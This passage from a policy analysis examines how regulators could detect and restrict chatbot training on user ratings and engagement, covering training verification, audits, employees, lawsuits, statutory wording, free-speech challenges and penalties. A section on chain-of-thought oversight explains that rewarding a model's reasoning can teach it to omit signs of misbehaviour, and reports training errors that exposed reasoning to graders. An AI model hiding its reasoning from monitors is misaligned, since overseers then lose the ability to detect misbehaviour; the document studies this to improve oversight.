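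Their procedure also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces new data as it trains and nobody can fix the dataset in advance. It therefore can't be used to check the stage in which the chatbot is trained with a reward for approval. But the reward model itself usually learns from a fixed set of judgments, so a verifier could apply the procedure there. She might also repeat the reward model's whole training, since Meta's heart predictor used only a million responses.

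*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software for detecting hidden additions to the training data. The software records compact fingerprints of the model's weights and data at every update, and links the records so that altering one breaks the chain. It also repeats a random sample of updates to confirm that the declared data produced them. A verifier can later check whether the developer used or left out a particular example. In a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

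In their tests, Liu and Sharma repeated 1% of updates. If repeating a false update always exposes it, a developer that hid ratings in 100 updates would have a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.99 to the power of 100). With 300 updates, the chance would fall to about 5%. Meta's training on hearts ran for about 10,000 steps, and a company that hid ratings throughout a run that long would almost certainly be caught.

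Liu and Sharma tested their system on pretraining, with models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Its practical version assumes that developers can't tamper with a protected program running on their own machines. If a company used the system for reinforcement learning, the record could confirm which scores the chatbot received but not what the reward model was trained on. The company would need a separate record for the reward model, and perhaps another for any model that had judged the reward model's training examples. A search for an exact conversation could miss one the company had rewritten before training.

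Confidentiality is another obstacle. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that developers will probably not want to reveal their training data, weights and settings. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Liu and Sharma designed their records to keep the training method private. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm a computation without revealing its inputs, would offer stronger guarantees, but Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow, citing one system that takes up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

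### Public summaries of training data

None of the chatbot laws and bills discussed so far requires proofs of this kind. Two other laws require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the summaries are too general to reveal much about user signals.

OpenAI published a summary of its training data under California's AB 2013, which requires developers to give a high-level description of the datasets they used. For labeled data, the description must include the types of labels, and a thumbs-up is arguably a label. But the summary's brief reference to information from users and trainers would be accurate whether or not OpenAI used a reward based on thumbs ratings.

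The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the user-data entry in the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, a developer must state whether it trained on people's interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its other services. A company that trains on any chats will answer yes, so a yes does not show whether it trained on ratings. An answer of no would be more useful, because a regulator or former employee could contradict it. The entry does not require the developer to disclose how heavily it weighted a reward or why it launched a model.

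### What California's auditors could find

The independent audits under Adam's Law could go further. According to the text reproduced by GovBuddy, an operator must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a companion chatbot, whichever is later. It must have another audit every two years, and before any substantial modification that its own risk assessment finds would increase the risk to children.

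The operator must give the auditor all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, and must keep those documents for five years after it stops offering the chatbot. The limit on using children's data begins in July 2027, up to 18 months before the first audit. If an operator trained on children's ratings in that period, the relevant documents should still exist when the audit takes place.

The auditor must describe the controls that the operator uses to comply with the limit on children's data. The law doesn't make clear whether this limit bars training on children's ratings. If it does, a thorough auditor would have to find out whether those ratings were used to train a reward model. She might also ask whether the operator used children's return visits to choose which model to release. She would have no similar reason to look for adults' ratings, because the law doesn't restrict training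 on them.

The public will learn much less than the auditor. The operator must publish a high-level summary within 90 days of receiving the audit report and send a more detailed one to the attorney general. The attorney general can obtain the report itself only "for cause", and the operator may redact trade secrets if it gives a reason. An operator would probably argue that its reward formula is a trade secret.

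According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version of the bill required annual audits under rules written by the attorney general, who could share the audit reports with researchers under confidentiality agreements. It also required a process for giving qualified researchers anonymized and aggregated audit data. The final text drops these provisions.

Many smaller companion apps are also exempt from the audits until 2032, when the exemption for operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue ends, according to National Law Review. The rules for auditors depend on another bill, AB 1405. If it does not take effect by January 1, 2027, Adam's Law requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and bars operators from tying an auditor's pay to the findings. If AB 1405 does take effect by then, a version of Adam's Law without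 those provisions applies, presumably because AB 1405 has its own rules for auditors.

### Employees, lawsuits and embedded evaluators

Employees have so far revealed more about launch decisions than any public summary has, including the role of return visits in the April update. An engineer who builds a reward knows what it contains and can explain a name like "quality_v7" that would puzzle an auditor.

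Section 6 of the U.S. Senate substitute version of the Youth AI Privacy Act would prohibit a developer or deployer from firing, demoting, threatening or otherwise retaliating against anyone who reports a violation of the act or cooperates with an investigation. It would therefore protect an engineer who reported that her company was training on the ratings of known minors, but probably not one who reported a reward based on adults' ratings, because the act doesn't prohibit such training.

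The bill also preserves the existing powers of state attorneys general to compel testimony and documents. Before suing, an attorney general could use these powers to follow up a tip from an employee. If a regulator knows which dataset or meeting to ask about, a company has a much harder time hiding the answer among thousands of irrelevant files.

In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other, plaintiffs can also obtain reward code, test results and internal messages. Their lawyers can question the people who made a launch decision under oath and compare their answers with what they wrote at the time. But the evidence must be relevant to the case. Families suing OpenAI over a death may have good reason to ask what made the model encourage dependence, while a user who complains only that a chatbot overpraised her poem is unlikely to reach discovery.

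Discovery is also slow. A chatbot company could release and retire many models in the three years that the states' case against Meta took, so discovery is better suited to establishing what a company did than to preventing it. Courts often keep sensitive documents confidential, and if the parties settle, the public may never learn what the documents contained.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could in principle act sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to allowing such evaluators in, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who could read reward code and training logs might notice a reward based on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings before launch. But Amodei made the commitment in an essay about slowing the development of the most powerful AI,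 and evaluators chosen for that purpose may have little interest in user ratings unless their instructions mention ratings.

The table compares what each of these sources could reveal.

| Source | Ratings used in a reward | Engagement used in a launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 summary | Possibly, as a type of label | No |
| EU summary | Only whether the developer trained on user interactions | No |
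| Adam's Law audit | Children's ratings, if the law bars training on them | Possibly, for children's data |
| Employee | Yes, if she worked on the reward | Yes, if she took part in the decision |
| Discovery | Yes, if relevant to the lawsuit | Yes, if relevant to the lawsuit |
| Embedded evaluator | Yes, with access to code and logs | Only with access to test results and launch discussions |

### When developers try to exclude a signal themselves

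AI companies already have experience trying to keep information out of a reward. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reward depends on this reasoning, the model may learn to leave signs of misbehavior out of it, and developers then lose a useful way to monitor the model. Some developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from graders during training.

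Anthropic has failed several times to keep a model's reasoning hidden from the reward function during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. An older model, Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether preventing this was a priority.

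Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during Mythos Preview's development. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but wrote that the same rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. The company had also checked its training environments (the tasks and their scoring rules) for other faults beforehand, and found numerous problems but did not catch every faulty environment in time.

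These incidents show that a company's honest assurance can be wrong. Before Anthropic found the error, an executive could have testified in good faith that the reward function did not have access to Claude's reasoning. A company that promises to exclude user ratings could be mistaken in the same way, so outsiders need evidence both that it intends to comply and that it has tested whether the ratings are excluded.

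Exclusion may still be possible despite these failures. Redwood says OpenAI appears to have kept its models' reasoning out of the reward. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on the reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority. A company would presumably take more care to comply with a legal ban.

Redwood estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error, provided the inspector knew what to look for. If an error affects 8% of cases, the chance that 100 independent samples all miss it is about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would miss an error affecting 0.01% of cases 99% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require about 30,000 samples. Redwood suggests checking influential stages, such as the end of training, more closely.

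Redwood also proposes an automated test in which a developer changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. An auditor could adapt this to user signals by switching a recorded thumbs-up to a thumbs-down and recalculating the reward. If the reward changed, the company would be using the rating directly. But the test would not detect a reward model trained on past ratings, because that model can score a new answer without a current rating. The auditor would still need to trace the reward model's training data.

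User signals are probably harder to exclude than reasoning. A model's reasoning usually has its own field in the record of an episode, whereas ratings and usage data may pass through many teams and influence which examples a company keeps. Even a separate field doesn't fully isolate reasoning. Redwood suspects that much of the pressure on Claude's reasoning comes from graders seeing the thinking that the model does in its answers. Similarly, a company could remove every thumbs-up from its data and still train on users' approval, through conversations in which they write "thanks, that's exactly what I wanted to hear".

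## Whether the rules can be worded and upheld in law

Even if an auditor finds children's ratings in a reward model, a prosecutor can act only if the law covers what the company did with them. Legislators have tried three wordings. The federal Youth AI Privacy Act would bar training on a known minor's personal data. The June 2026 version of California's SB 1119 targeted validation "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The enacted version targets praising or flattering a child out of proportion to the context.

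### Three wordings and five practices

The table applies each wording to a chatbot with both child and adult users, and assumes that the company knows which users are children.

| Practice | No training on a minor's personal data | No validation to optimize engagement | No disproportionate flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on thumbs-up ratings | Banned for children's ratings | Banned only if engagement is the main purpose or effect | Depends on the replies |
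| Training on pooled retention figures | Unclear | Banned if the model learns to validate users | Depends on the replies |
| Choosing a release by retention | Allowed | Banned if the chosen model validates users | Depends on the replies |
| Learning from paid raters | Allowed | Allowed, unless the raters select for engagement | Depends on the replies |
| Training on accepted code | Banned for children's code | Allowed | Allowed |

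The data rule bars training on children's thumbs-up ratings but not on adults'. Under the purpose rule, a company could argue that it used ratings to please users rather than to retain them. Meta would have had trouble making this argument about hearts, because it chose them partly for their correlation with retention.

A company might train on pooled retention figures by comparing two styles of reply. If 62% of users who received the warmer style returned within a week, compared with 58% for the plainer one, the company could reward warmth in training. No individual child's record would enter the training run, so the data rule might not apply. The purpose rule fits better, but only if the warmer replies validate what users want. If they were just funnier, the purpose rule would not stop the company from training for engagement.

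The data rule doesn't cover choosing which model version to release based on user retention, because that isn't training. It also doesn't cover ratings from paid raters, because those aren't user data. The purpose rule could cover these ratings if the company asked the raters to pick the most engaging replies, as Meta did for its AI characters.

The last row shows where the data rule is weakest as a remedy for flattery. The rule stops a company from learning which code suggestions a 16-year-old accepted, although that is among the most defensible uses of an approval signal. It still allows the company to release whichever chatbot teenagers find hardest to stop using.

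Under the flattery rule, the result depends on the chatbot's replies and on whether the company took reasonable measures to prevent excessive praise.

### When a company knows that a user is a minor

The federal data rule depends on what the company knows about a user's age. The U.S. Senate substitute counts both actual knowledge and knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", which includes what a reasonable and prudent person would have known. A company couldn't safely ignore a user who mentions her tenth-grade chemistry class every week. But the bill doesn't require companies to collect ages or install age checks. Its test also concerns a specific user, and a company can know that a tenth of its users are teenagers without knowing which ones.

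A rule that applies only when a company knows a user is a minor gives companies a reason not to find out. OpenAI, for example, planned to keep ads away from users it believed to be under 18. A company that labels accounts this way would struggle to deny knowing a user's age when it trained on her ratings, and would have a weaker defense than a company that never tried to identify teenagers.

California avoids much of this problem by making operators either determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from 2027 parents will be able to set up a child's device to send apps an age bracket, which developers must treat as the main indicator of age.

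If that method fails, the text reproduced by GovBuddy directs operators to rely on the age determination required by another California law, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024. Technology companies have challenged that act in court. A ruling against its age checks could remove the fallback in Adam's Law, even if nobody challenged Adam's Law itself.

### Whether pooled signals are still personal data

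A thumbs-up stored under a girl's account is clearly her personal data. If the company removes her name but keeps the conversation, she may still be identifiable from her school, her friends and the quarrel she describes. A figure such as "62% returned within a week" does not identify anyone.

The federal bill covers information that a company could reasonably link to a person or device. California's definition excludes properly de-identified data, as does the text EPIC (2026) proposed in testimony on H.B. 952, a Maryland chatbot bill. A pooled figure would probably fall outside all three definitions.

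However, the company still has to calculate the figure. The federal bill bars processing a minor's data "for the purpose of training", and its definition of processing includes analyzing and organizing. If engineers analyzed children's visits to train a model on the result, they arguably broke the rule before training began. The company would have a better defense if a finance team had already calculated the same percentage for a quarterly report and the engineers used that.

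A legislator could close this gap by covering any figure calculated from minors' activity. But privacy would no longer be a good justification, because the percentage reveals nothing about any particular child. The legislator would have to defend the rule as a limit on what companies may optimize for.

### How a prosecutor would prove purpose

Companies rarely release a model for one reason. Suppose a launch memo reports that a new version raised retention by 2%, cut complaints by 5% and cost 10% less to run. A prosecutor would have to show that retention was the primary purpose of the release, but each manager could sincerely name a different purpose.

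The June wording also covered primary effects, which are easier to measure than motives. But people also return to chatbots for reasons other than validation, such as help with passing exams. To show that validation made users return more often, the prosecutor would need to compare two versions that differed only in how much they validated users, and the company may never have built such a pair.

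EPIC proposed a narrower purpose rule for Maryland. It would bar developers and operators from using data about users' emotional state or mental health vulnerabilities to tailor outputs so that people use a chatbot longer or more often. An investigator could look for this specific kind of data and ask how the company used it. The rule would also protect adults.

The rule would probably do little about ordinary training on ratings, though. The original Maryland bill referred to tailoring "algorithms", which EPIC considered vague for chatbots, so EPIC suggested "outputs" instead. That change may have narrowed the rule, because tailoring an algorithm could easily describe training, while tailoring outputs more naturally describes personalizing replies.

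### When one company trains the model and another runs the chatbot

Suppose a homework app uses a model made by a large AI developer. The app company knows its users' ages, but only the developer controls the model's training, and the developer may know nothing about the users.

The federal bill's training ban applies to deployers, which make chatbots available to users. The app company is clearly a deployer, so it may not train on a known minor's data or transfer the data to others for training. But it has to send the children's messages to the developer to get replies. If the developer later trained on those messages, the app company could say it had transferred them only to get replies, and the developer could say it was not the app's deployer.

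A developer that also runs its own chatbot is a deployer of that product, and a court might apply the ban to it more broadly. The bill's limits on advertising and compulsive features avoid this gap because they name both developers and deployers. Adding developers to the training ban would help, although a developer that had no way of knowing the users' ages would still have a defense. Contracts may already cover much of the gap, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default.

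Adam's Law holds the operator responsible for flattery, even if it results from another company's training. The operator can change the system prompt, filter replies or choose a different model, but it can't change the reward the developer used in training. The measures that count as reasonable may therefore differ between a small app and a company that trains its own models. EPIC found a more basic problem in the Maryland bill, which used "developer", "operator", "chatbot provider" and "controller" seemingly interchangeably and defined only "operator".

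### Speech or conduct

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, so companies will argue that limits on training and replies regulate what they say. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Laws that affect speech regardless of its content face a less demanding test, called intermediate scrutiny. Laws that regulate only conduct usually raise no First Amendment problem.

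The closest appellate ruling concerns California's 2024 social media law. The law bars platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. These feeds select other users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued to block the law.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, left the feed rules in place, mostly because NetChoice had not supplied enough evidence. Whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so the court needed details from individual platforms. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote for the court that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions. One that responds solely to users' behavior "probably is not expressive".

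TikTok, Meta and YouTube then asked for an injunction themselves. Judge Edward Davila refused on August 5, 2026, in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, because the companies had not shown that the feed rules were likely to infringe their First Amendment rights. Both rulings were preliminary, so the companies could still win.

Nelson's distinction helps the case for restricting user signals. A reward for return visits reinforces whatever brings people back, much like a feed that shows users what they appear to want. By contrast, Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are directions from people about how a chatbot should behave. A ban on engagement rewards would not affect those documents and would remove the part of training that least expresses the developer's views.

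Developers could answer that no chatbot responds solely to user behavior. The developer chooses the signals, weights them and combines them with rewards for honesty or safety, and those choices may be editorial. Developers could also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* to show that a limit on the use of data can violate the First Amendment. In that 2011 case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. But Vermont's law singled out marketing and the companies that did it, while a ban on all training with minors' data applies regardless of what the resulting model will say.

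Courts elsewhere have been less favorable to states. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against designs and algorithms that social media companies know can have harmful effects. The court found that the law prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). In February 2026, another federal judge blocked Virginia's limits on minors' use of social media (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). The Arkansas ruling is more worrying for a rule on effects, because a ban on whatever companies know to be harmful can cover almost any kind of content.

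### Whether a chatbot's replies are protected

These rulings concern social media, where people write most of the posts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had developed a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected the company's First Amendment defense and let the case proceed as a product-liability suit. The case later settled. The ruling shows that a judge may treat a chatbot as a product, but it was an early decision by a trial judge and doesn't bind other courts.

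The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection went further in their analysis of SB 1119, concluding that the state can stop an AI "operating on its own". They relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in the 2024 Supreme Court case *Moody v. NetChoice* that First Amendment protection may weaken as an AI system makes more decisions without human direction. A developer who trains a language model can't predict every reply the way a programmer who writes explicit rules can.

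One difficulty is that developers do try to shape their models' replies. Another is that people may have a right to receive information even if the chatbot has no right to speak. Law professor Cass Sunstein, whom the staff quote in support, also warns that restrictions on AI speech might violate people's rights.

The staff added that the bill mostly covered abhorrent content that could lead to liability if an adult said it to a child. This is a good defense of the clauses on self-harm and sexual material, but it is weak for the flattery clause because an adult can legally tell a 13-year-old that her poem is as good as Emily Dickinson's.

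### Why the flattery clause is more exposed

If courts treat a chatbot's replies as speech, the flattery clause will probably face strict scrutiny, because a judge has to read a reply to decide whether it contains too much praise. In an opinion by Judge Nelson, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a much smaller restriction, a California rule that barred platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. The court found the rule likely unconstitutional because the state could instead encourage voluntary filters or educate families about them. A company that offered parents a setting for a blunter chatbot could make the same argument against the flattery clause.

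Meta nevertheless agreed in its 2026 settlement to hide like counts from minors, so a state can sometimes obtain through a settlement a restriction that it could not impose by statute.

The limits on time and memory in Adam's Law look more likely to be upheld. The Ninth Circuit upheld a rule that made minors' accounts private by default, because the rule applied regardless of what was posted. The court accepted that reducing children's access to a worldwide audience could reduce habit-forming use. A two-hour daily limit also applies regardless of the chatbot's output, although it restricts children's access to information more severely than the privacy rule does.

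The flattery clause could also be challenged as vague. The court rejected NetChoice's argument that "addictive feed" was too vague, because the statute defined the term without relying on the word "addictive". A law with clear criteria is not unconstitutionally vague just because some cases are difficult. California's legislature dropped the definition of sycophancy from SB 1119 and did not define "disproportionate to the context", so the state would have less statutory text to rely on.

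EPIC warned Maryland about another phrase, "capable of meeting a user's social needs", because different users have different needs. Adam's Law depends on a definition of companion chatbots that contains nearly the same words. A successful challenge to that phrase would threaten much more of the law than the flattery clause.

EPIC advises states to target replies that a company would not claim as its own expression, such as encouragement to commit suicide. Some flattery may qualify, since OpenAI publicly disowned the flattering behavior of its April 2025 update. But a company that deliberately gives its chatbot a warm and admiring personality would probably defend that personality as its own expression.

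A trade group would find it harder to defeat a data rule outright than the flattery clause. To have a whole law struck down for restricting too much speech, challengers must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the lawful ones. For the feed rules, they had to explain the workings of many different algorithms. Challenging a broad training rule would require similar evidence from many developers. The flattery clause raises much the same issue for every operator, so a court could decide a challenge to it with fewer facts.

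If a court struck down the flattery clause, the rest of Adam's Law could survive, because the law allows courts to remove an invalid clause and keep the others. The Ninth Circuit did this with the rule on like counts.

Companies may also object to notices and public reports. NetChoice (2026), in a suit against a Minnesota law, argued that the government may not compel a company to carry the government's preferred messages. That argument could apply to repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human. It is less relevant to a limit on training, which doesn't make the company say anything.

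### Federal preemption

Congress can override state law, but the U.S. Senate substitute for the Youth AI Privacy Act would let states keep or adopt any law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users. Judges might have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual rules. For example, the federal bill would ban advertising to known minors, while California's Adam's Law allows some ads based on what a child asks for during a session. A company could comply with both by showing no ads, so this difference need not invalidate Adam's Law.

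House lawmakers added chatbot requirements called the SAFE Bots Act to a broader children's bill, the KIDS Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The effect of such a law on California would depend on which state laws its preemption clause replaced. If it replaced only state rules on chatbot disclosures, it would not affect limits on training. But a clause covering every state law relating to chatbots and minors could remove all of Adam's Law, even if the federal law did not mention flattery or training.

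In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge some state AI laws in court. His executive order also called for federal legislation that would preempt such laws but exempt state child-safety protections.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a state law remains in force unless Congress preempts it or a court blocks it. The order's exception for child safety applies only to the proposed legislation, not to the task force's lawsuits, but it gives states a political reason to limit their rules to children. A ban on training with approval or engagement signals from users of any age would better match the evidence on flattery, but would be harder to defend as a child-safety law.

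### Whether penalties would outweigh the gain

Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek a penalty for every child a violation affects, capped at $5,000 if the operator was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally, according to the text reproduced by GovBuddy. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of a penalty × penalty per child > gain per affected child.

Suppose an operator unlawfully trains a model on ratings from 200,000 California children and earns an extra $50 million from it, or $250 per child.

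| Penalty per child | Total penalty | Chance of a penalty needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $100 million | 50% |
| $5,000 | $1 billion | 5% |
| $15,000 | $3 billion | 1.7% |

At the maximum amounts, even a small chance of a penalty would be enough to deter violations. But these are only upper limits, and a judge might hesitate to impose $1 billion for ratings that harmed no identifiable child. The gain may also come from users everywhere, while the penalty depends on the number of children affected. If the same model earned an extra $2 billion worldwide, a penalty of $5,000 per child would recover only half of it, even if the penalty were certain.

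The total also depends on who counts as affected. If a company violates the data limit, that could mean the children whose ratings it used, or everyone under 18 who talked to the resulting model. For flattery, prosecutors may have to estimate how many children received disproportionate praise. Local prosecutors have some reason to do this work, because penalties go to the office that brings the case.

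Private lawsuits add little pressure on training. Adam's Law lets children sue over violations of its rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, notices and chatbot conduct, but not over its data limit, so a child whose ratings were unlawfully used to train a model has no claim under the act. A child flattered by a chatbot can sue only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The final text omits the punitive damages that the June version allowed.

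The U.S. Senate substitute would have let parents sue over unlawful training and seek punitive damages, though the committee later weakened or removed parents' right to sue. The substitute also treats violations of the training ban like violations of an FTC rule, for which civil penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

The FTC has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built from data that its Kurbo app had unlawfully collected from children. Both companies settled, so no court had to decide in those cases how far the FTC's power extends.

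The Senate substitute does not mention model deletion, but it lets state attorneys general ask for any relief that a court considers appropriate. Adam's Law has a similar provision for public prosecutors. Courts might therefore order deletion under either.

The burden of deletion depends on which models the order covers. A company could cheaply replace a reward model like Meta's heart predictor, and if the order covered only that model, the company could keep every chatbot it had already trained with it. If the order covered those chatbots too, the company might have to repeat months of training and offer an older product in the meantime. Having a checkpoint from before the violation would considerably reduce this burden.

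Deletion also comes too late if the company has already retired the model. If a case took as long as the states' suit against Meta, a chatbot company might already have made all the money it could from the unlawful training.

For a large company, an order to delete the trained chatbots would probably be the strongest deterrent, provided that it came while they were still in use and that the company also had to pay for its past gains. For a small app whose users are mostly children, the per-child penalties alone could exceed its revenue. Deletion suits a rule against using certain data much better than a rule against flattery, because flattery can come from data the company was free to use. In that case, a court could order the operator to change the chatbot's replies, but there would be no unlawful dataset to determine which models should be deleted.
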